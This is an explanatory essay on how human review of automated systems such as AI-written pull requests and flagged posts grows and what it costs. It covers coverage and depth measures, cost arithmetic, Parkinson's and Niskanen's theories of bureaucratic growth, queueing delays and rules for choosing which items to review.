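# How human review of automated systems grows over time, and what it costs to keep

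## What human review is and how its workload and cost are counted

In human review, a person checks what an automated system has produced or decided and can approve, change or reject it. Organisations use it when they have given a job to software but do not trust the software with all of it. Reviewers read code written by AI agents, rule on posts flagged by a classifier, hear appeals from users, or help driverless vehicles that get stuck. Some employers keep reviewers because a law requires it. Estimates of whether these roles grow, and of what they cost to keep, depend a good deal on what one counts.

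### A pull request and a flagged post

To propose a change to code on GitHub, a widely used code-hosting site, a developer opens a *pull request* (PR), which other people can review before anyone merges the change. A reviewer reads the changed lines and then comments, approves or requests changes, the three options listed in GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. The reviewer can attach remarks to particular lines or write nothing, and an approval with no written comment from the reviewer is a *silent approval*. In an open-source project, the person who decides which changes to merge is a *maintainer*.

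Code review began as a check on other people's work, but an AI agent can now write a pull request. Under the rules in GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, reviews by Copilot, the company's AI assistant, do not count toward a required approval, and a developer who assigned Copilot to a task cannot approve the pull request Copilot opens for it.

A content moderator enters later in the process. According to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, a platform usually matches an upload against a database and the post goes live within seconds, before classifiers or other users flag it. Flagged posts go to moderators unless the software removes them automatically, in which case a person may or may not review them. Meta's *How review teams work* describes a queue of posts that each reviewer judges one by one. Reviewers can judge nudity at a glance, but they need context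 to judge bullying because it depends on how two people know each other. A reviewer who cannot settle such a case can pass it to a subject specialist. This is an example of *escalation*, in which an automated system or a junior reviewer passes a case to a person with more authority or skill. An *escaped error* is an error that passes through review and takes effect, such as a bug in an approved PR.

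### In the loop and on the loop

The developer and the moderator can both stop something, but they differ in what happens when they are absent. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their definitions on this difference. A person is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce an effective decision without them, and *on the loop* if the process runs to its end by default but the person can prevent, modify or override the result. They compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. An older scale of automation levels places the two next to each other. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux argue that the human's causal role changes in kind between these levels, and that a mandatory sign-off remains a gate however routine it becomes.

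A PR reviewer is in the loop when the repository's administrator has made approval a condition of merging. Without that setting, the author can merge even if the reviewer requests changes. Even with it, GitHub lets repository owners and administrators merge a PR that nobody has approved. The moderator is on the loop for publication, because posts go up without waiting for her. But if the platform leaves a flagged post up until she rules, she is in the loop for removals. Baum and Laux accept splits like this, since whether someone is in or on the loop depends on which decision one has in mind. Their example is a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its route unaided.

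People on the loop may also work live or after the fact. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who read logs of students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The conversations were already over, so the tutors could criticise an answer but not stop it, and their work barely counts as human review. A reviewer who checks a batch before release, by contrast, can still keep a bad item from taking effect.

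Human review is also narrower than human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate activity by people whose assigned task is to monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. This definition includes developers who watch aggregate performance for drift and compliance officers who enforce regulations. An engineer who retunes a classifier based on monthly statistics is overseeing it without reviewing any individual items.

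*Review coverage* is the share of all items that at least one person reviews. A gate fixes coverage at 100% for the items behind it, so if volume doubles, either the review hours double or each item gets less time. An organisation with reviewers on the loop can let coverage fall instead. A gate can also take very little reviewer time if the people at it click "approve" without looking. Baum and Laux hold that such rubber-stamping is not oversight, and that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect better than a perfunctory one in it. Coverage should therefore be reported with *review depth*, which is how thoroughly a reviewer examines an item, measured for example by minutes spent or written comments. Both proxies are imperfect, and a reviewer who approves without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong.

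### Three things "the role has expanded" can mean

When people say a review role has expanded, they may mean that there are more reviewers, that each reviewer has more work, or that the job includes new duties.

The *reviewer pool* is the number of people who do review work in a given period. It is often hard to count because some reviewers also do other work. In January 2022, Meta described a pool of over 15,000 reviewers at partner companies, plus full-time employees who reviewed content as part of a larger set of responsibilities. Whether to include those employees in the total is a matter of choice. In code review, the same problem applies to nearly everyone, since most developers review between stretches of their own programming.

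*Review load* is the amount of review work per reviewer in a given period, measured in items or hours. The choice of unit matters because the two don't always change together. Meta says its reviewers once spent the vast majority of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them harmless. Its software now ranks content by severity, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules, and reviewers get more of the severe, novel and complex cases. A reviewer with this mix of cases may well decide fewer posts in a day but work just as long. Reviewers' duties have also grown, because the company uses each decision to train the software.

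In the study by Faas and colleagues, tutors took on more duties with no new staff. They already taught weekly sessions and graded exercises. The course then had each tutor also review at least five AI conversations a week, a minimum of 40 across the group, regardless of how much the 159 students chatted with the AI.

When the number of reviewers falls, the workload of those who remain need not rise, because a company can have people review less of the content. Facebook responded to a shortage of moderators this way in March 2020, when it announced that it would rely more on AI to sort user reports and that no human would review some of the flagged content. According to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023), the company still was not fully reviewing flagged posts three years later.

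Coverage figures depend on what the denominator includes. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, to which online platforms must report their moderation decisions, held about 3.8 billion decisions from the six months to early September 2026, and 43% of them were fully automated. The database includes only decisions that platforms took against content, not the posts they left alone, and a decision that is not fully automated may still have involved very little human attention. The remaining 57% is therefore not a measure of how much content people reviewed.

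### The cost identity

Three lines of arithmetic connect these quantities:

- review hours = items × coverage × minutes per reviewed item ÷ 60
- reviewers = review hours ÷ productive hours per person
- cost = reviewers × paid hours per person × loaded hourly wage

The loaded wage is pay plus the employer's other costs for the worker, such as payroll taxes and benefits. Productive hours are the hours a person spends reviewing, and they are fewer than paid hours for good reasons. For example, the Victorian Government's *Moderation staffing levels*, guidance for public bodies in the Australian state, advises employers to staff moderation teams so that people get time away from distressing material.

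A hypothetical platform handles 1,000,000 items a month, and people review 5% of them at 2 minutes each, which comes to 50,000 items and 1,667 hours of review. At 120 productive hours a month per person, the platform needs about 14 reviewers. Each is paid for 160 hours a month at a loaded wage of $30 an hour, so together they cost about $67,000 a month, or $1.33 per reviewed item. The table shows what happens when one term doubles and the others stay the same.

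| What doubles | Review hours | Reviewers | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,667 | 14 | $67,000 |
| Items, to 2,000,000 | 3,333 | 28 | $133,000 |
| Coverage, to 10% | 3,333 | 28 | $133,000 |
| Minutes per item, to 4 | 3,333 | 28 | $133,000 |
| Productive hours, to 240 | 1,667 | 7 | $33,000 |
| Paid hours, to 320 | 1,667 | 14 | $133,000 |
| Loaded wage, to $60 | 1,667 | 14 | $133,000 |

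The row for productive hours is only a hypothetical calculation, since nobody reviews for 240 hours in a month with 160 paid hours. If every paid hour were productive, the platform would still need between 10 and 11 people and pay $50,000. Eliminating idle time can therefore cut the bill by a quarter at most, while the number of items can grow without a fixed limit.

On the same platform, review can have "expanded" in one sense while shrinking in another. Suppose software takes over the easier half of the reviewed posts, and the 25,000 that remain need 5 minutes each. Review hours rise to 2,083 and the pool of reviewers to about 17. Each reviewer's load is still 120 productive hours a month, but it falls by 60% when counted in posts, from 3,600 to about 1,440.

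Published cost models have much the same form. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, proposes a model for software projects in which AI agents do much of the work. Review cost is the number of human checkpoints, times the hours each takes, times the reviewer's fully loaded hourly cost, plus the cost of human rework on rejected output. The number of checkpoints corresponds to coverage above, and ranges from one per feature for low-risk work to one per agent action in safety-critical systems. El-Ramly has not yet validated the model on real projects, and the $30 an hour in its worked example is illustrative, like the $30 here. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to the questions that pass between a nuclear regulator and companies seeking licences. It splits the questions into tiers by complexity, multiplies the number in each tier by that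 tier's hours per question, subtracts the share of labour that automation displaces, and prices the remaining human review. The tiers improve on a single average because a small shift toward hard cases can outweigh a large drop in easy ones.

*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), which concerns AI models that grade recorded conversations with voice assistants, offers a case closer to practice. A trained human rater needs 6 to 8 minutes per session, three raters score each session, and a weekly batch has 100 sessions. At 7 minutes per rating, the batch takes 35 hours, which the paper equates to 0.88 of a full-time post. Because three people score every session, a coverage figure of 100% understates the work threefold unless "minutes per item" includes all three raters' time. The 0.88 figure is 35 hours divided by a 40-hour week, which assumes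 that raters do nothing else. At the invented platform's ratio of productive to paid time, the job would take about 1.2 people.

The paper proposes letting AI models score first and having people spot-check 10% of sessions, which it estimates would make 1,000 sessions a week feasible with no extra raters. Using the identity, 1,000 sessions at 10% coverage, with three raters each spending 7 minutes per session, again take 35 hours. The true figure would be higher because the plan also keeps full human review for two contentious scoring dimensions out of eight. About the same number of raters would handle ten times the volume, but a person would hear a much smaller share of the sessions, so whether human review grows or shrinks depends on the measure.

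An identity is true by definition, so it can't be used to forecast anything until someone specifies which terms change together. One thing to specify is the *staffing rule*, the quantity an organisation holds fixed when volume changes. If volume doubles at the invented platform, holding coverage fixed means hiring 14 more people. Holding reviewer hours fixed means hiring nobody, and either coverage drops to 2.5% or reviewers spend one minute per item instead of two. Holding the number of escaped errors fixed is the most demanding rule, because twice as many errors arrive and a smaller share of them can get through. That takes more coverage, more depth or both.

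The number of items may also change. *Induced submissions* are extra items that people submit because review has become faster, cheaper or easier to obtain. If the platform halved review time to one minute and people submitted 50% more items as a result, review hours would fall by a quarter instead of half.

### What the identity leaves out

The formula covers only the cost of the time people spend reviewing items. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of how American states might check food-assistance cases, notes that its labour figures cover review and not the full cost of putting each approach in place. Its hourly rate is also $30, but that is the state's share after a reimbursement, so the full cost of an hour of review is higher.

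Training can be the largest cost of human review. This was the case in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a project in which people and AI models together wrote detailed video captions. The cost of training annotators before they produced anything usable was the main reason the team capped its first release at about 4,000 videos. Training also continues after the first weeks. Meta, for example, gives its reviewers regular coaching, refresher sessions and policy updates. Turnover adds to the cost, because each departure means training a replacement.

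Human review also includes checking the reviewers' own work. In the captioning project, reviewers corrected annotators, and managers audited the reviewers at random and handled regrade requests. Only some organisations count this work in their minutes per item. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, from a professional association for people who do this work, notes that "review time" usually means the time for one decision by one reviewer but sometimes means the total for an item, including escalations and quality checks. Two companies that both report 2 minutes per item can therefore have quite different workloads.

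Appeals send finished items back for another decision. Code changes can also need repeat reviews. If a repository has the relevant settings turned on, GitHub cancels a pull request's approval when the author pushes new code, and someone has to review it again. A count of pull requests would include it only once, even if reviewers did the work two or three times.

The three lines exclude the harm and lost time caused by waiting for review. Ofcom observes that flagged posts typically wait a while before a moderator sees them, partly because resources are limited. A harmful post that stays up in the meantime adds nothing to the reviewing department's costs, and neither does a developer who sits idle until a colleague approves a change. The invented platform's 14 reviewers have almost no slack, so a busy week would leave a backlog, but the monthly cost would still be $67,000.

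## Theories of why a review role grows once it exists

More items to check usually mean more reviewers, but several writers have argued that staffs grow even when the work does not. Most of them had government offices in mind, and some of their arguments fit review roles better than others.

### Parkinson's two claims

The best-known argument comes from *Parkinson's Law* (Parkinson, 1955), an essay by a British naval historian for *The Economist*. It makes two claims that are easily confused. One is that work expands to fill the time available for it. For example, an elderly lady with nothing else to do takes all day to send a postcard that a busy man could send in three minutes. The other is that the number of officials would rise at much the same rate whether the work grew, shrank or disappeared.

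The claim that work fills the time available and the claim about staff numbers could each be true without the other. If the first is true, reviewers with a quiet week will spend longer on each item, even if nobody is hired. Psychologists can test this in a laboratory. The second claim is about the size of the reviewer pool, and it is the one Parkinson meant by his law.

Parkinson gave two reasons why staff numbers grow. Officials want subordinates rather than rivals, and they make work for each other. Suppose an official, A, feels overworked. If he resigned, he would lose his pension, and if he split the job with a colleague, he would have a competitor for promotion. So he asks for two assistants, C and D, because a single assistant would share his work and become almost his equal. When C also complains of overwork, C gets two assistants, and D must have two as well to keep the peace. Seven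 people now do what A used to do alone. They draft a reply, consult each other and pass the file around, and A, who works later than ever, edits the draft back to what he would have written by himself.

The idea that staff make work for each other applies quite easily to human review. One reviewer's decision can become an item for a senior reviewer, an auditor or an appeals team, even in a month when no new posts arrive. The idea that staff multiply their subordinates is harder to apply, since it requires people who can get assistants by asking for them. A moderator at a contractor cannot do that, though the manager of a moderation department might be able to.

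Parkinson's main evidence was the Admiralty, the department that ran the British navy. Between 1914 and 1928, the number of capital ships in commission fell from 62 to 20 and the number of officers and men fell from 146,000 to 100,000, while the number of Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569. To the objection that new technology had made the navy harder to run, he replied that the number of dockyard officials and clerks, who should have felt this most, grew by only 40%, compared with 78% for officials in London. He gave the growth rate for Admiralty officials as 5.6% a year, which is the total percentage rise divided by 14. The compound rate is about 4.2%. Colonial Office staff rose from 372 in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954. He excluded the years from 1939 to 1947, when the staff more than doubled, and reported growth of 5.24% a year before that period and 6.55% a year after it.

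Parkinson picked these two departments himself, and the number of ships is a poor measure of an Admiralty official's workload. The comparison also spans a world war, which may well have left plenty to administer even if few ships remained.

He then put the law into a formula:

x = (2k^m + p) / n

Here x is the number of new staff a department needs each year, k is the number of staff who seek promotion by appointing subordinates, m is the number of hours spent answering internal memos, p is the number of years between appointment and retirement, and n is the number of units the department administers. Some copies of the essay print 2km, probably because the superscript was lost; a blog post, *Parkinson's Law - a correction* (2023), prints m as an exponent. Parkinson wrote that the answer always lies between 5.17% and 6.56% of existing staff, but that version gives about 10^99 new staff a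 year for a department with ten officials seeking promotion, 100 hours of memos and 20 ships to administer.

Much of the essay, including the formula, is a joke. *Parkinson's Law and an Ironic Rhetoric of Management* (Sebestyén, 2022) describes how the satire came to serve as management theory. In the preface to the later book, Parkinson proposed classifying textbooks on administration as fiction, and credited his own findings to an unnamed "vast and costly research establishment". Writers on management have since cited him in earnest on headcount and efficiency. He did draw on experience. According to The Irish Times' *Why work will always expand to fill the available time*, he got the idea in 1944 as a major at a joint army and navy headquarters that was overwhelmed with paperwork. But the essay is better treated as a source of hypotheses than as evidence.

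### A model of staff who enter, rise and leave

Half a century later, three complex-systems researchers in Vienna turned the joke about subordinates into working mathematics. In the second of the three models in their paper, Klimek, Hanel and Thurner (2008), in *Parkinson's Law Quantified*, follow a department year by year:

1. Everyone enters as a subordinate.
2. Each year a subordinate wins promotion with probability p or quits with probability γ. Promoted officials also quit with probability γ.
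3. Each promotion brings in r new subordinates on average.
4. Anyone who reaches τ_R years of service retires.

Write n⁻(τ, t) for the number of subordinates with τ years of service in year t, n⁺(τ, t) for the promoted staff, and N⁻ and N⁺ for the two totals. Then:

- n⁺(τ+1, t+1) = (1 − γ) n⁺(τ, t) + p n⁻(τ, t)
- n⁻(τ+1, t+1) = (1 − γ − p) n⁻(τ, t)
- n⁻(0, t+1) = r p [N⁻(t) − n⁻(τ_R, t)]

(The paper prints τ on both sides of the first two equations, but its later algebra needs the extra year. It also starts with a promotion probability that varies with service and then averages it.) Adding up over all lengths of service gives the totals:

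- N⁻(t+1) = a N⁻(t), where a = [1 − γ + (r − 1)p] (1 − q₋)
- N⁺(t+1) = b N⁻(t) + c N⁺(t), where b = p(1 − q₋) and c = (1 − γ)(1 − q₊)

q₋ and q₊ are the shares of subordinates and of promoted staff who are at retirement age. The factor (r − 1) appears because each promotion removes one subordinate and adds r new ones. In the long run, the department's size is multiplied by λ = a each year, with b/(a − c) promoted officials for every subordinate. The department grows exponentially if λ is above 1 and shrinks if λ is below 1.

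If p is constant, the condition for confining growth, λ ≤ 1, reduces to something simpler. Let P be the chance that a new entrant wins promotion before quitting or retiring:

P = p/(γ + p) × [1 − (1 − γ − p)^τ_R]

Growth stays limited as long as r × P, the average number of successors each entrant brings in, is at most 1. With the paper's drop-out rate of 1% and an assumed 40-year career, a department that adds two subordinates per promotion grows once the yearly chance of promotion passes about 2.2%. With three subordinates, the threshold is about 1.3%. With only one, the department always shrinks because some entrants are never promoted.

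None of these numbers comes from staffing records. Klimek and colleagues chose the 1% for their diagram and let r and p vary. They call the parameters measurable but do not measure them, and the paper's only dataset, on the size of national cabinets, belongs to a different model. The equations also contain no variable for work, so staff growth regardless of workload is an assumption of the model, not a finding. The Irish Times overstated the result when it reported that the law had stood a "rigorous test of mathematical analysis".

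The model also assumes that nobody replaces people who quit, which is odd for a review team. New staff arrive only when someone is promoted. If 30% of a moderation team left each year and each promotion brought in two people, the team would have to promote about 30% of its juniors every year to stay the same size. Moderation teams that grow despite high turnover must be growing for some other reason.

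### Managers who want bigger budgets

The economist William Niskanen instead assumes, in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), that the head of a bureau tries to maximise the bureau's total budget, because pay, power, reputation and ease of management all rise with it. He also assumes that the bureau receives a lump sum for its whole output rather than a price per unit, so it can make its funders an all-or-nothing offer.

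If the value of one more unit is a − bQ and the average cost is c + dQ (these letters are unrelated to those in the staffing model), the bureau expands output to Q = 2(a − c)/(b + 2d), where its budget just covers its total cost. It stops earlier only if it first reaches Q = a/b, where another unit is worth nothing. In Niskanen's example, the value of one more unit is 200 − Q and the average cost is 75 + 0.25Q. A competitive industry would produce 100 units, and the bureau produces 166.7. An auditor would find no waste, because the budget of 19,444 equals the lowest possible cost of that output, but the last unit costs 158.3 and is worth 33.3.

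A review department of this kind would do each check efficiently but do far too many. Better tools would not reduce its budget. If the starting cost in the example falls from 75 to 50, output rises to 200 units and the budget rises slightly, to 20,000. If the cost falls again to 25, output and budget stay the same, and 5,000 of the budget becomes slack. Niskanen also expected bureaus to spend time promoting demand for their services, for instance by citing public "need".

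Niskanen's assumptions partly fit a company's review department, whose head usually gets a yearly budget from above and charges nobody per decision. But the theory has not done well as a general account of officials. Weimer (2013), in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, calls its empirical record mixed, and Burke (2006), in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, says most tests have shown its validity to be limited. Julie Dolan, in *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002), found that senior American federal officials tended to want less government spending than the public did, even in their own departments' fields. Niskanen himself changed the model in 1975, and the later version predicts inefficient departments as well as large ones. As Weimer explains, the official in this version cares about the gap between the budget and the minimum cost. Civil service rules stop him from pocketing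 the difference, so he takes it as perks and an easier life.

### Rules that pile up, and blame that falls on one side

Reviewers apply rules, and each extra rule can add seconds to the review of an item. Research on workplace safety offers the closest parallel. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that firms found new requirements easy to add, especially after an incident, and hard to remove. A serious event often led to a blanket requirement that also covered work without that risk. One superintendent complained that "they just add stuff without actually seeing if it works or not". In myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, organisations did not ask for evidence before adding a safety activity, which made activities easier to add than to remove.

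The same habit would be expensive in a review team. On the invented platform from the cost identity, reviewers spend 2 minutes on each of 50,000 posts a month. If every incident adds a 10-second check to each review, then after 12 incidents each post takes 4 minutes, and the platform needs twice the review hours for the same number of posts.

External rules can also lead an organisation to write more of its own, a process that *Do Rules Breed Rules?* (2016) examines at the company Gasunie. However, Schulz (1998) tracked rule-making at a large American research university and found that it added new rules more slowly as the stock of rules grew. He argues that existing rules already cover most of what comes up, so the organisation meets fewer situations that call for a new one. If review checks follow the same pattern, their number would keep rising, but more and more slowly. A platform that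 keeps meeting new kinds of abuse might not see that slowdown.

People add checks more readily than they remove them, perhaps partly because blame is unequal. People notice when a reviewer lets a harmful post through, but not when a check was never needed. *The Paperwork Pandemic* (2025), a blog post by a safety practitioner, describes the fear of being blamed if one deletes a rule and something then goes wrong.

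If a check costs $1.33 per post and catches a $1,000 error once in 10,000 posts, it saves an average of only 10 cents per post before its cost, so the company should drop it. But a manager who would be held responsible for the error, and whose pay does not depend on the review bill, will keep it. The argument is plausible, but the blog post offers no data for it. It should also be weaker where people notice the harm from needless review, because a developer who waits three days for an approval will complain, and so will a user who loses a harmless post.

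### Submissions that follow capacity

Extra review capacity may induce more submissions, much as a wider road can attract traffic. The number of items to review would then depend partly on capacity, not only on outside factors as assumed so far. If a maintainer starts answering pull requests within a day instead of a month, people who would not have bothered may send one.

How much this matters depends on how strongly submitters respond. Suppose submissions are proportional to m^(−ε), where m is the minutes of review per item and ε measures the response. Total review hours are then proportional to m^(1−ε), so faster review saves hours if ε is below 1 and adds them if ε is above 1. In the earlier example, halving review time brought in 50% more items, so ε is about 0.58. Submissions would have had to double to cancel the saving. In practice, submitters probably care less about the reviewer's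 minutes than about their own wait and their chance of acceptance, so a real estimate would use those.

Growth in review caused by added review capacity is easy to confuse with growth caused by a larger volume of work. When AI agents make code easier to write, pull requests multiply whether or not anyone has improved review. Separating the two effects requires a case where review capacity changed and little else did. Natural experiments in open-source software can provide such cases.

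Growth in the workload should be the default explanation for growth in review. If the number of reviewers and the number of items both double, ambition, rules and blame aren't needed to explain the increase. Kiewiet, in *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, recalls that many early observers similarly attributed the expansion of the public sector to rising affluence and a desire for social progress. Parkinson's Admiralty figures are interesting only because the number of officials rose while the navy shrank.

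### What makes a role shrink

The simplest limit on growth is a budget that someone else sets. A company can refuse to hire and let coverage fall, as Facebook did with some flagged posts in 2020. Niskanen suggested ways to make officials want smaller budgets, such as cutting the salaries of a bureau's top 5% when it spends more on the same output, or letting bureaus compete for the same work. A company creates similar competition when it gives moderation contracts to rival suppliers.

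Automation reduces the number of items people review or the time each one takes. Whether the reviewer pool shrinks depends on which items the software handles and who controls the money saved. If the department keeps it, it may extend review to posts that nobody looked at before. Automated decisions can also create work for reviewers when users appeal them.

The third force is approval without examination, which can reduce the work of review while the role looks unchanged. In Parkinson's story, Official A has "every excuse for signing the thing unread", but he reads it anyway and gets home late as a result. If reviewers on the invented platform gave half of their posts 10 seconds each, review hours would fall from 1,667 to about 900 a month while coverage stayed at 5%. Unequal blame may encourage this, because it gives managers a reason to keep the check in place but not to find out how carefully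 anyone does it.

None of the sources above is about reviewing automated systems, so the predictions in the table are inferences from their arguments. Load means hours of review per reviewer. In the first two columns, the volume of submissions is taken as given, except for theories in which submitters react.

| Theory or force | Volume is flat | Volume rises | Review capacity is added |
|---|---|---|---|
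| Work fills the time available | Headcount and load steady | Headcount steady; less time per item until the slack runs out, then load rises | Items take longer, so load does not fall; submissions unchanged |
| Officials multiply subordinates and make work for each other | Headcount rises anyway; load stays high | Same as with flat volume | Headcount keeps rising; load does not fall; submissions unchanged |
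| Managers maximise budgets | Headcount steady but too large; load may be slack | Headcount rises by more than a competitive supplier's would; load steady | The department keeps the capacity and reviews more; load steady; it may solicit submissions |
| Rules accumulate | Time per item rises, ever more slowly; headcount or load follows | Headcount or load rises faster than volume | Load falls at first, then new rules raise it; submissions unchanged |
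| Blame is unequal | Headcount or load rises after visible errors and does not fall back | More errors get through, so checks rise faster than volume | Extra checks absorb the capacity; load steady; submissions unchanged |
| Submissions are induced | Headcount and load steady | Load rises; longer waits then deter some submissions | Submissions rise; load falls less than expected, or not at all |
| Plain growth in volume | Headcount and load steady | Headcount rises in proportion, or load does if nobody hires | Load falls; submissions unchanged |
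| Fixed budget | Headcount and load steady | Headcount steady; load rises, or coverage or depth falls | Managers cut other capacity to stay within budget; load and submissions unchanged |
| Automation | Headcount or load falls, unless the remaining items are much harder | Headcount rises more slowly than volume, or falls | If the capacity is software, headcount or load falls; submissions unchanged apart from appeals |
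| Approval without examination | Headcount steady; load falls | Headcount steady; items per reviewer rise but load barely does | Load falls; depth does not recover; submissions unchanged |

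## Models of how much review is needed and what it costs

Most of these theories predict the direction of a change but not its size. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives numbers for one part of the problem, which is how much spare capacity reviewers need to keep items from waiting too long.

### Slack and delay

Take a single reviewer who handles items one at a time. Items arrive at random, λ an hour on average, and she can finish μ an hour on average when she has work. If arrivals are independent of each other (a Poisson process) and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones, the mean time from an item's arrival to its decision is

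W = 1/(μ − λ)

Suppose a reviewer takes 10 minutes per item on average, so she can finish 6 an hour. When 4.8 items arrive an hour, she is busy 80% of the time and the mean time to a decision is 50 minutes. When 5.7 arrive, she is busy 95% of the time and the mean is 200 minutes, so a 19% increase in arrivals quadruples the delay. At 6 or more an hour, the backlog keeps growing.

Items wait because arrivals and review times vary randomly. If an item arrived exactly every 12.5 minutes and every review took exactly 10, nothing would wait. In practice, sometimes three items arrive together or one takes an hour, and the reviewer needs spare time later to catch up. Making review times more uniform therefore shortens the delays. If every review took exactly 10 minutes and only the arrivals were random, the two delays would be 30 and 105 minutes.

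Slack costs money because the employer pays for the reviewer's idle time. At $30 an hour, each item costs $6.25 when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and $5.26 when she is busy 95% of the time. The busier schedule saves the employer 99 cents per item, but each item comes back two and a half hours later. The saving is worthwhile only if an hour's delay costs less than about 40 cents, which is unlikely for a pull request that a developer is waiting for. But other people bear the delay, so a manager who looks only at the review budget will tend to reduce the slack.

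Larger teams need proportionally less spare capacity. When two such reviewers share one queue and are each busy 80% of the time, items take 28 minutes on average from arrival to decision, compared with 50 for a single reviewer who is equally busy, because one can take the next item while the other is stuck on a long one. If only one maintainer understands some part of the code, nobody else can take the next item that involves it.

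Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, apply the same formula to academic journals, where AI has helped authors write more papers. Submissions to *Management Science* rose 22%, from 4,710 in 2024 to 5,735 in 2025. If a journal's reviewers were working at 80% of capacity before such a rise, and nothing else changed, decisions would take almost eight times as long under the formula. The paper calls this the "capacity cliff".

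In practice, review depth usually falls. In Bhargava and colleagues' model, the number of papers a journal can process equals its total reviewer hours divided by the hours it spends on each paper. An editor can therefore keep up with submissions by using fewer reviewers per paper or asking each for less time, but the decisions will be less accurate. A review team that does the same will report a steady queue and headcount while its reviews become less thorough.

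*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes limiting arrivals instead. It argues that hiring reviewers raises capacity but doesn't limit how fast the load grows. An institution would fix the load it admits to review in each period, and people who submit more than their allowance would pay a cost that rises with the load they impose. This would protect the reviewers, but some of the waiting would move to before submissions are admitted.

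### Staffing rules

A queueing model takes the number of reviews as given. How many reviews an organisation needs depends on its staffing rule. Let N be the number of items, e the share of them that contain an error, c the review coverage and d the detection rate, which is the share of errors that reviewers catch in the items they review. If reviewers pick items at random, a share c of the errors comes before a reviewer, who catches a share d of those. So

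escaped errors = N × e × (1 − c × d)

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 items a month with an error rate of 2%, and people review half of them and catch 80% of the errors in the items they review. They catch 80 of the 200 errors, and the other 120 get through. Then a better model halves the error rate to 1%, and volume triples to 30,000 items. The table holds the detection rate and the minutes per review constant.

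| What the organisation holds fixed | Coverage | Reviews | Escaped errors | Escaped errors as a share of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 5,000 | 120 | 1.2% |
| Number of escaped errors | 75% | 22,500 | 120 | 0.4% |
| Coverage | 50% | 15,000 | 180 | 0.6% |
| Reviewer hours | 17% | 5,000 | 260 | 0.9% |
| Share of items with an escaped error, at 1.2% or less | 0% | 0 | 300 | 1.0% |

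The same improvement in the software multiplies the review work by 4.5 or eliminates it, depending on whether the organisation limits the number of escaped errors or the error rate. An organisation that promises no more than 120 escaped errors needs 22,500 reviews, while one that promises an error rate of 1.2% needs none, because the model now meets that target without review.

Over this range, model accuracy affects the number of reviews less than the rule does. To hold escaped errors at a fixed number E, people must do (N − E/e)/d reviews. If the error rate had stayed at 2%, they would have had to review all 30,000 items, so the more accurate model saved 7,500 reviews. Changing the rule saves the other 22,500. For 5,000 reviews to be enough to keep escaped errors at 120, the error rate would have to fall to 0.46%, less than a quarter of where it started.

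Better accuracy helps less than expected here, partly because rarer errors are harder to find. If the error rate had fallen as fast as volume rose, to 0.67%, the 30,000 items would contain 200 errors, the same number as the original 10,000. But reviewers choosing items at random would need to read 15,000 of them to catch as many errors as before. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that better accuracy may also cause some of the extra volume, since people use a system more when it makes fewer mistakes.

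The detection rate, d, is the most fragile part of the formula, because experimental evidence suggests that reviewers catch less under load. If d drops from 0.8 to 0.6 in the new situation, people must review every item to keep the count at 120. If d drops below 0.6, even reviewing every item will not be enough.

Detection can also fall because the items get longer. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model how likely a growing AI-written document is to be sound when a reviewer makes a fixed number of checks and finds nothing wrong. Suppose a document has a 20% chance of containing one false claim, and the reviewer checks ten claims without finding it. If the document makes 20 claims, the chance that it is sound rises from 80% to 89%. If it makes 100, the chance rises only to 82%, and the reviewer would have to check 50 claims to reach 89%. Both documents count as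 reviewed in a coverage figure. The same would be true of a pull request that grows from 50 lines to 500 while the review time stays at ten minutes.

### Choosing which items to review

Random review is wasteful if anyone can tell which items are likely to be wrong. For a given item, let p be the probability of an error, L the loss if it escapes, and k the cost of a review. Without review, the expected loss is pL. With review, the organisation pays k and still expects to lose p(1 − d)L. Review is therefore worth its cost when

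p × d × L > k

If reviewers sometimes reject good items, the expected cost of those rejections also belongs on the right-hand side. On the invented platform from the cost identity, a 2-minute review costs $1.33. If reviewers detect 80% of errors, a review is worth its cost when the item has more than a 1.7% chance of containing a $100 error. For a $1,000 error, the threshold is 0.17%.

There may be more items above the threshold than reviewers have time for. A minute spent on one item is then a minute lost to another, and the rule becomes

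p × d × L / t > w + s

where t is the number of minutes the review takes, w is the cost of a reviewer's minute, and s is the extra value that minute would have in its best alternative use. When reviewers have time to spare, s is zero. When they don't, they should rank items by the loss averted per minute and work down the list until the hours run out. Here is an invented example, again with a detection rate of 80%:

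| Item | Chance of error | Loss if it escapes | Minutes to review | Expected loss averted | Loss averted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 10% | $50 | 2 | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Code change | 2% | $1,000 | 20 | $16.00 | $0.80 |
| Profile photo | 1% | $50 | 1 | $0.40 | $0.40 |

A minute of a reviewer's time costs 67 cents, so the post and the code change are worth reviewing and the photo is not. If reviewers don't have time for both, they should review posts first, even though an error in the code costs twenty times as much. This organisation should hire more reviewers, because an extra hour spent on code changes would cost $40 and avert $48 of losses.

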